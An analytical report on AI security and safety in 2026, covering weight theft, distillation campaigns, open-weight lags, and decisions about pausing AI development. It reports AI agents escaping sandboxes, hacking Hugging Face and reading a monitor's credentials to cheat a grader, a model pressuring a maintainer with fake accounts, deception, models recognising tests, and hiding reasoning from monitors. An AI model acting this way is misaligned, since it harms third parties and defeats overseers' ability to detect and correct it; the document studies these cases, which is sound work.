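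The intrusion at OpenAI is closer to what Aschenbrenner feared, because the attacker took algorithmic secrets. But that theft and Ding's both happened before June 2024, so they support his complaint about poor security without showing that his prediction came true. In April 2026, within the forecast period, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. Toner thinks much of it could probably help train advanced models. But she doesn't identify the hackers, and the stolen data doesn't amount to an AGI breakthrough.

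Ding was convicted more than two years after he stopped copying. At that pace, someone who stole a breakthrough in early 2026 would not be convicted until 2028 or later.

### Security for model weights

No theft of a frontier model's weights appears to be publicly known. Toner calls the weights the companies' "crown jewels", but her examples of theft involve methods, chip information and training data.

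How hard it would be to steal weights depends on the thief. In a 2024 report that Toner cites, the American research organisation RAND proposed five security levels, based on the strongest attacker each would probably stop:

- SL1 stops amateurs.
- SL2 stops professional hackers who make a limited, opportunistic attempt.
- SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 stops routine operations by the most capable states.
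- SL5 stops those states even when they make the theft a top priority.

An AI that could do research by itself would be a top target for any intelligence agency, so its weights would need SL5. RAND judged that companies would need help from the national security community to reach that level.

The protections Anthropic announced in May 2025 included limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights. The company aimed them mainly at non-state attackers, not the state attackers that define SL4 and SL5. In April 2026, Toner told senators that American AI companies were still vulnerable to hackers and insiders. Christiano estimated in November that companies would need at least a few months to protect their training algorithms, which implies that they had not yet done so.

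### How distillation works

Distillation lets a company learn from a rival's model without breaking in. Its engineers send questions to the stronger *teacher* model and train their own *student* model on the answers. Google researchers developed an early form of distillation in 2015, and AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Toner stresses that nobody can steal a whole model this way, because the student never receives the teacher's weights. But a developer can use the answers to speed up or skip parts of training.

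Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of getting access anyway through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The companies concentrated on Claude's strongest skills, such as programming and using software tools.

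DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges, but the number of exchanges is a poor measure of their value. In some of them, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades as rewards when training a student model with reinforcement learning.

A company can ban a distiller's accounts, but resellers quickly replace them. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Each request could look innocent by itself, so Anthropic searched for large numbers of similar requests from linked accounts. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Stricter checks would catch more distillers, but Toner warns that they would also block some legitimate customers.

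### The September advisory and China's denials

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory about these campaigns. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, they accused six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They believed the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than saying the government ordered it. The agencies advised American developers to improve detection, change the answers they give suspected distillers and share what they learn with one another.

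Chinese officials rejected the accusations the next day. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports a commerce ministry statement that called the claims groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese AI companies.

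The commerce ministry is right that the technique is common, but this doesn't answer the complaint about false accounts. A company that distils its own model has no terms of service to break. It is less clear whether distilling a rival's model also counts as stealing a trade secret, and Toner treats this as an open legal question.

Outsiders can't fully check the evidence. Anthropic says it matched some accounts to named researchers at DeepSeek and to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it holds the records itself. It also competes with the companies it accused and supports export controls against China. The three agencies' advisory somewhat strengthens the case, though part of their evidence may have come from the same American companies.

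### Weights that developers publish

Most Chinese AI laboratories also publish their models' weights and source code, as Luong (2026) explains in *Two Loops*. Other developers then adapt the models, and by March 2026 they had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

A developer that publishes weights cannot recall them, because each download is a complete copy that runs on its owner's computer without any contact with the developer. Even a search for every identical file online would miss modified versions, whose weights differ. A court can order people to delete their copies, but it can't reach everyone or check that they obeyed.

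Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model, and each has an independent 99.9% chance of deleting it when asked. The chance that all of them do is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005

or about 1 in 22,000. Only one of them has to keep a copy and post it again.

The last chance to prevent this is before the weights are published, and that period can be short. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that British and American government testers ran on Moonshot's model in July 2026. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The testers found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. If they had found a serious danger, they would have had at most 11 days to persuade Moonshot, a Chinese company, to change its plans.

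### How far behind China is

Since 2023, Chinese models have taken an average of seven months to match American models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. These figures cover little or nothing after 2025.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer figure of 93 days. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that an American model had reached 93 days earlier, so China's best public model was no more than about three months behind on this measure. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights a month before. It grew because the lag increases by a day every day until the follower releases a better model.

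The estimates also depend on the method, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose American companies release a model that scores 100 in January and one that scores 120 in May, and a Chinese model scores 110 in August. Counting from the May model, the first to beat 110, gives a lag of three months. Counting from the January model gives seven months. A straight line between the two American models reaches 110 in March, which gives a lag of five months. Raschka counts from the first model to match or beat the score, so his method tends to give the shortest lag of the three.

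Estimates of how far open-weight models in general trail closed models have also fallen. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months after January 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean the models are closer in ability. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. If the whole frontier has sped up that much, a follower three and a half months behind now trails by as much progress as a follower seven months behind did before.

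All these figures also compare public models. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a rival that is three months behind the public version is six months behind the private one. That private lead matters most in an intelligence explosion, because the company would use its best AI for its own research first.

### How much distillation explains

CyberScoop quotes the three agencies as saying that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. In April, Toner told senators that it was probably not the main reason those companies had kept up. She thought several other factors were at least as important, including real innovation by Chinese researchers. These claims are compatible, since a company can rely heavily on a method that saves it only a few months. The agencies may also have seen intelligence that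 Toner had not, though they published the advisory weeks before a summit at which the two governments expected to discuss AI.

The amount of text is small by the standards of AI training. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.3% of a training set of ten trillion. This comparison understates their importance, because developers use such answers late in training to teach particular skills. Still, most of what a Chinese model learns must come from other sources.

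Distillation is also better suited to following a leading developer than to overtaking one. A developer can't copy a model's answers until it has access to the model, so if collecting the answers and training on them takes two months, its own model will be at least two months behind in whatever it copies. That model may also learn the skills imperfectly. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote that the copies lack the full abilities of the American originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

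Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after the American model it matched. If Moonshot had only copied that model, it would have had to collect the model's answers, train on them, test the result and publish it in that time. Moonshot probably did much of the work itself, perhaps with help from answers it had collected from earlier models.

Reasoning models are a good test of how long a method stays secret. Aschenbrenner thought reinforcement learning was one of the approaches that might take AI past the data wall. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept the method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, and published its weights and a paper explaining its training. R1 was 130 days behind the o1 preview on Raschka's measure.

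It isn't clear how much of R1 was DeepSeek's own discovery. Just Security reports that OpenAI later told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and collected its models' outputs. Whether DeepSeek copied the breakthrough or worked it out, secrecy protected OpenAI for only about four months after release, plus however long the company had used the method privately. Once DeepSeek published its paper, anyone could learn a similar method without stealing anything.

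The American crackdown on distillation may provide better evidence. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months because of the crackdown, export controls and problems with chips. If it grew from three months to nine, distillation would account for only part of the six-month increase.

### How long each loss lasts

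The United States didn't have the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wanted, so leaks since 2024 cannot have destroyed it. The largest gap Epoch AI has measured since 2023 is 14 months. Leaks may have stopped a longer lead from developing, but the case of R1 suggests that tighter security alone would not have created one, because rivals can learn a lot from seeing what a released model can do.

Most of the known leaks probably shortened companies' leads over their competitors by months. Ordinary training methods and answers from an old model both lose value as better models appear, so anyone distilling a model has to keep collecting new answers. Stolen chip designs could stay useful for longer if China gained the factories to make the chips, although newer designs would probably exist by then.

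Even stolen weights might save a thief only a few months at present. A Chinese company three months behind would gain about three months by stealing the best public model, or perhaps six by stealing a private one. The theft would also alert the victim, which might then improve its security before it had something more valuable to protect. This could be one reason no theft of weights has come to light. Stealing weights would be worth more once a model could do AI research by itself, and the theft of such a model is what Aschenbrenner feared most.

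An open-weight model may be out of date as a product within a year, but if it can help criminals break into computers, it will keep that ability for as long as anyone has a copy. It will become less dangerous only as people repair the software it can attack. AISI's figures give a rough idea of how long defenders have to prepare. If a closed model gains a dangerous cyber ability in January and open models stay four to seven months behind, a model with a similar ability will become available for anyone to download sometime between May and August.

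## Whether failures give warning and can be repaired

Defenders get a few months' warning of a new cyber ability because closed models gain it before open ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most other dangers from AI to give warning too, so that people can learn from small failures what to fix before a large one. Yudkowsky expects people to learn too little from the small failures about the final failure. Several AI systems misbehaved seriously in 2026, and these cases are some evidence of whether developers notice such failures in time and what they do afterwards.

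### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately in *sandboxes*, which are isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. Instead, they got onto the internet, left messages for one another and broke into Hugging Face, the website for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model the company never intended to release.

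The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages were among these. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. Most already had the right answer through an earlier trick, but they believed that the automatic grader would also check how they had got it. The grader didn't check this, so the break-in gained them nothing.

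*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including login details for a monitoring tool that had raised an alert about them. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that the agents had also hacked four other services, which it did not name. OpenAI's account, published eight days later, describes how one agent took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing platform.

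OpenAI had several chances to stop them:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet | Work continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call staff let the test run |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal system | Security staff rebuilt the system and testing resumed, but by 8 July the agents had found another way out |
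| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of login details | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and connected them to the break-in the next day |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first warning and the decision to stop. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The failure gave plenty of warning, but the people who saw the early signs did not understand them or did not pass them on to those who could have acted, so better warnings alone would not have fixed the problem.

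### What OpenAI repaired and paused

OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and tightened the isolation of its sandboxes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August, while smaller runs continued.

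OpenAI now requires automated monitors to read the actions and written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI has also introduced an alignment test that can block a model before employees use it, according to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra.

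OpenAI says its new monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it improved those monitors using lessons from the incident, so catching the same behaviour again is an easy test. More encouragingly, the models became over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems when OpenAI added the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. The company already had these safeguards, as well as monitors that read its models' reasoning, but had used neither in the tests that went wrong.

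This supports the view that ordinary good management can prevent many AI failures. In July, five weeks before the detailed reports came out, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said that the agent had not "gone rogue" and had simply cheated at the task it was given (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI also saw the incident mainly as a security problem at first, but in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* it now attributes the incident to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company still treats the problem as mostly ordinary.

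The incident isn't harmless even if it was only cheating, as Woodward describes it. The imaginary shop manager who records false sales is also only cheating, and that is enough for Yudkowsky's argument. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round their restrictions, so better sandboxes would leave part of the cause in place. The company says it is now training models to stop and report when a task seems impossible, which addresses the cause more directly.

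Outsiders have seen only part of the evidence. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and examined events up to 13 July. They did not cover the final week, when the agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. They found that some agents had disguised their commands to fool the automatic grader, which could also mislead a person reading the records. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of future incidents to be able to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

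### A model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI dealt with another fault before it reached customers. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back. These faults mattered more because the model could do complex work with less human help (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

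The tests found a fault, the company gave up a launch, and a replacement followed within weeks. People who doubt that AI failures will be irreversible hope problems will be handled this way. Competition didn't force the company to release a dangerous model, which is evidence against the view that it always will.

But withholding a model from customers protects people only if the danger begins with its release, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was for internal use only. The decision to withhold the model also depended on its deception being clumsy enough for testers to notice. If developers revise a model until it passes, they may end up with an honest model or with one that deceives only when the tests can't catch it. Nobody can tell from GPT-6.2 Astra's release which of these happened, although better tests could show it.

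### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognises tests could pass them without being safe. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models have a dangerous fault, and a test catches 8 of them and flags no safe models. Of the 92 models that pass, 2 are dangerous, or about 2%. If faulty models usually recognise the test and hide the fault, so the test catches only 2, then 8 of the 98 that pass are dangerous, or about 8%, compared with 10% before testing.

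Models now suspect very often that they are being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it and found that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. It is therefore hard to treat the model's good behaviour in those tests as a sample of how it acts when it suspects nothing. The institute published the result in December 2026 with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

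When a model remarks during a test that it may be being tested, the remark does not show that the model believed this or behaved differently because of it. Nor does it show that the model can tell tests from real work. If the model had the same thought in 90% of real tasks, the thought would hardly help it decide when to misbehave, but if it had the thought in only 1% of them, the thought would be an excellent guide. Testers therefore also need to know how often the thought occurs in ordinary use.

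Anthropic measures something narrower: how often a model's awareness of a test shapes its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of the company's audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not say how, or how much, the model's choices changed.

In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's own cyber tests, a model named Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. This did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The model had reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), and Mythos 5 often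 attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They conclude that bad behaviour is important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation, though good behaviour is weaker evidence in that case.

### A fall from 39% to 3.1%

Anthropic's own tests suggest a large improvement. In a sandbox the company had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security reported the figures in November 2026 in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

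The newer model clearly behaved better in this test, by a factor of almost 13. The cause is less clear. Suppose that training had changed nothing, and that Mythos 5.2 behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test but otherwise broke the rules as often as Mythos 5. If it recognised a share *s* of the scenarios, then

0.39 × (1 − *s*) = 0.031

which gives *s* ≈ 0.92. Recognising tests could therefore explain the whole fall, but only if the model recognised 92% of them and never slipped in any. The institute's 96% keeps that possibility open, though it comes from a different test and counts passing suspicions as well as firm beliefs.

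Another comparison suggests that awareness of tests is not the main cause of good behaviour. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 broke the rules in 3.3% of scenarios, almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2, although awareness of tests shaped its choices less often (36% of audits against 43%). If awareness were the main cause, the difference in rule-breaking would probably be bigger. Two models are too few to settle the matter, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness explains why newer models behave better.

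Even if training explains all of it, the figure measures how often a model broke the rules, not how much harm it could have done. A company that ran 1,000 similar tasks at a 3.1% rate would still have about 31 violations, and one of them might do more harm than the rest combined.

### When monitors can read less

OpenAI's main repair relies on models writing down their reasoning where a monitor can read it, but models increasingly don't need to write it down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, describes a test in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only problems that would take about six.

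Newer models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when testers tell them to, though this is still hard for them over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models leave things out without being told to. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues expected oversight to get harder, based partly on 25 interviews with experts. The December follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than expected.

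A model can become safer and harder to monitor at the same time. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's tests suggest that the model respects restrictions more reliably than its predecessor, but its reasoning reveals less. If so, small failures would become rarer, and each would leave fewer clues. Monitors can check a model's actions as well as its reasoning, and the institute still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

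### Safety measures that only postpone failure

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue that preventing small failures could even be harmful. If a climber is certain to fall, equipment that only helps them get higher makes the fall worse. The philosophers assume that AI will eventually fail, that a more powerful AI will tend to do more damage when it fails, and that safety measures let AI become more powerful before it fails. On those assumptions, safety measures do more harm than good.

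Suppose the damage an AI could do doubles every year, and safety measures delay its failure by three years. The failure is then eight times as bad. If the measures also have a chance *q* of preventing the failure altogether, and reduce the damage from any failure to a fraction *m* of what it would have been, they lower the expected damage only if

8 × (1 − *q*) × *m* < 1

Measures that do nothing to limit the damage (*m* = 1) must have more than an 87.5% chance of preventing failure. Measures with a 50% chance must also cut the damage by more than three quarters. The condition is harder to meet if the delay makes a recoverable failure irreversible.

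One reply is that safety research might succeed, so failure isn't certain. Another is that good safeguards limit the damage as well as delaying it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that fallible people have to design and run every safeguard, and that the balance between an AI's power and its safeguards will fluctuate until the safeguards fall short. They may be right over a very long period, but that doesn't show that the failure must be catastrophic. Aircraft makers are fallible too, and flying has become much safer while aircraft have become larger. The calculation also leaves out any good the AI does in the three extra years and anything researchers learn in that time.

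The argument also assumes that an early failure ends the development of more powerful AI. A developer may instead recover from a small early failure and continue, in which case the failure has prevented nothing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), less than seven weeks after it stopped the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. It had better safeguards by then, but it was still building more powerful models. A developer can also pause without a failure, as Anthropic did for a few weeks when it delayed its next training run.

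The argument is strongest against measures that hide a fault without removing it. Training a model until it passes one particular test could do that, and so could filtering out bad outputs that the model keeps producing. The argument applies less to isolation and to monitoring that people act on, because these limit the damage or reveal the fault. Researchers can also learn from failures without letting dangerous systems fail in public, by deliberately producing the same faults in small models, as Christiano proposed.

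### What would count as evidence

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were too weak to stop OpenAI from switching them off. The attack was not a critical try, so recovering from it, or from dozens like it, doesn't show that people would recover from a failed critical try. If a catastrophe proved Yudkowsky right, nobody would be left to record it, so the evidence has to come from smaller failures. The most informative are those in which an AI tries to avoid correction.

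Suppose a model hid its actions from its developer and tried to keep itself running, but monitors built before the incident caught it. If the developer then found and fixed the cause, and the fix still worked in much more capable models doing real work, that would count against the view that there is no second chance. It would be evidence that lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones, which Yudkowsky doubts.

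Yudkowsky's case would be stronger if a model passed every alignment test and its developer then discovered, by luck, that it had been sabotaging the developer's research for months. It would also be stronger if a fault that developers thought they had fixed came back in the next generation of models in a form that was harder to detect. Agents that kept running after their developer and a government had both tried to stop them would support his case too, though they would show only that those agents could not be recalled, not that they could take over.

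The Hugging Face incident falls between these cases. The agents disguised some of their actions, but they also left thousands of messages where people could find them, and staff saw the signs but didn't act. A repeat would be more informative than the original, because OpenAI now has a rule that work should stop within 30 minutes of a serious alert unless staff can rule the alert out. If agents escaped again and staff took another eight weeks to stop them, the company would have had a chance to fix the problem and failed.

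## Whether irreversibility favours waiting

If people can't repair a failure, it seems sensible to learn more before risking it. Economists worked out in the 1970s when this reasoning is sound, which depends on how likely the failure is, how much people learn by waiting, and what happens in the meantime.

### Option value

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wild area, such as a forest, or preserve it. A community that keeps the forest this year can still cut it down next year, but it can't undo the cutting. If the community expects to learn more about what the forest is worth, keeping it has an extra value, because the community can still act on what it learns. This gain from keeping a choice open until more is known is called *option value*. In the same year, Claude Henry showed that planners who replace every unknown with its average will make irreversible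 choices too often, and neither his argument nor Arrow and Fisher's assumes that people dislike risk.

Suppose a developer can deploy an AI system now or one period later. A safe system yields 10 in each of two periods, and an unsafe one causes a permanent loss of 100. There is a 10% chance that the system is unsafe, and by waiting one period the developer will find out. The two choices are worth

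deploy now: 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8

wait and learn: 0.9 × 10 = 9

Waiting gives up a gain of 10 in 90 of 100 cases and avoids a loss of 100 in the other ten. A planner who forgot that the developer would learn something by waiting would deploy now, because deploying now is worth 8, while deploying blindly later is worth −1 and never deploying is worth 0. Henry described this mistake.

If the developer could undo the harm at a cost of 10, deploying now would be worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17, far more than waiting. Irreversibility therefore changes the answer in this case, but it doesn't always favour waiting. With a permanent loss of 100 and a chance *p* that the system is unsafe, waiting is better only if

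10(1 − *p*) > 20(1 − *p*) − 100*p*

which means that *p* must exceed one in eleven, or about 9%. The threshold falls as the possible loss grows. If the loss were 10,000, waiting would be better whenever the chance of harm exceeded about one in 1,000. People who count the loss of all future generations therefore have a reason to wait at risks that others would accept.

### Imperfect tests and impatient rivals

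The developer in the example learns for certain whether the system is safe. If the test misses a share *m* of unsafe systems, waiting is worth only 9 − 10*m*. A test that catches eight out of ten unsafe systems makes waiting worth 7, less than deploying now. Waiting for test results is worth less if models can recognise tests and hide their faults.

A rival has the same effect. Suppose there is a chance *q* that a rival will deploy the same kind of system in the second period without testing it. Waiting is then worth 9 − 10*q*, so a 10% chance is enough to cancel the gain. But the example starts close to the point where the two choices are equal, and at higher risks a rival matters less:

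| Chance that the system is unsafe | Deploy now | Wait, with no rival | Chance of a reckless rival that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 9.5 | Waiting is already worse |
| 10% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 20% | −4 | 8 | 60% |
| 50% | −40 | 5 | 90% |

These figures also assume that both systems have the same fault, so deploying first adds no danger that the rival wouldn't have caused anyway. If the rival's system has its own separate 10% chance of being unsafe, and the rival may deploy it whatever the developer does, deploying now is worth 8 − 9*q* and waiting is worth 9 − 10*q*. Waiting is then better unless the rival is certain to go ahead. A reckless rival is therefore a strong reason to hurry only if hurrying would stop it or if its system would have the same fault.

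### Learning from time and learning from use

Societies can use AI in some sectors and not others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers, and some can't switch back. For example, schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

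In their model, a sector should switch only if its immediate gain is larger than

*μ* × *λ* × *η* × (the lasting loss if it can't switch back)

where *μ* is the chance that a disaster is coming at all, *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector would be stuck. Suppose these are 20%, 10% a year and 50%. Their product is 1% a year, so a sector should switch only if the lasting loss is less than 100 times the yearly gain. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. After ten quiet years *μ* falls to about 8% and the limit rises to about 240 times the yearly gain, and after 20 years it is about 610 times. Adoption should therefore start where failure would do the least damage, go slowly at first and speed up later.

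Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and if its long-run benefits are enormous, a short delay loses only a small part of them. Companies would still adopt it too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-written disinformation that damages democracy.

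This result depends on how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, so they learn even while they wait. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead considers people who discover harms by using AI. Learning through use generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it.

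A small trial might reveal the harms while keeping most of the option value. Suppose the developer in the example can learn only from use, and tries the system at a tenth of full scale in the first period. If an unsafe system does a tenth of the damage in the trial, the plan is worth

0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.9

which is better than full deployment at once. If even a small trial causes the whole loss, the plan is worth −0.1. Trials are a good way to find faults whose damage grows with use, such as bad medical advice. They are a poor way to find out whether an AI would take over, since one copy might be enough.

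Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. They recommend that a regulator cap how far a company can scale up a technology in each period and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that, under their assumptions, no other rule gives society a better guaranteed result, even if the company knows more than the regulator and cares less about the harm. The proof assumes the regulator has authority over the company, so it doesn't cover a rival in another country.

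The value of waiting also depends on when it happens. In hindsight, Koh and Sanguanmoo think the pause many public figures demanded in 2023 would have been premature. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying alignment on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers far more, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

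### What delay costs

Waiting causes irreversible losses too. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that cured disease and ageing could prevent many later deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building one to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it.

He counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if their yearly risk of death stayed as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If launching superintelligence had a chance *x* of killing everyone, it would still raise life expectancy as long as

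(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or, in other words, as long as the risk was below about 97%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. If safety research reduces the risk over time, Bostrom's simplest model gives the best wait as

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is how fast it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. With a risk of 20% today, the results are:

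- If the risk falls by 1% of its level each year, launch at once.
- If it falls by 10% a year, wait about eight months.
- If it falls by 50% a year, wait about two and a half years.
- If it falls by 90% a year, wait about 15 months.

When safety research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. If the research is very fast, most of the possible progress comes early, so waiting longer adds little.

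The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which leaves people 40 more years on average, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The lower rate is more realistic for a wait of a few years, and using it lengthens the best wait in the third case from about two and a half years to more than four.

The 97% threshold is also hard to accept as a moral rule. Bostrom notes that *x* could stand for the expected share of people who die, instead of the chance that everyone does. The same calculation would then justify killing 97 people in every 100 so that the other three could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom doesn't present his results as a complete guide to policy, and he leaves out future generations. In 2003 he showed that counting them can make even very long delays worthwhile if the delays reduce existential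 risk.

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He suggests moving quickly until AGI is possible and then being ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully, because researchers learn most when they can study the real system. When he adds safety tests to the model, the best plan is to launch sooner if the tests go well and later if they go badly, rather than on a fixed date. Option value works the same way in the two-period example.

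He warns that pauses can have lasting effects. A temporary ban might become permanent, or governments might build an oppressive system to enforce it. If people paused too early and nothing happened, they might refuse to pause later when it mattered. He finds it more attractive for a front-runner to use some of its lead to work on safety, since that kind of pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

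### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has tried waiting on a small scale. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, which gives better security for the weights and better alignment as the main reasons. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

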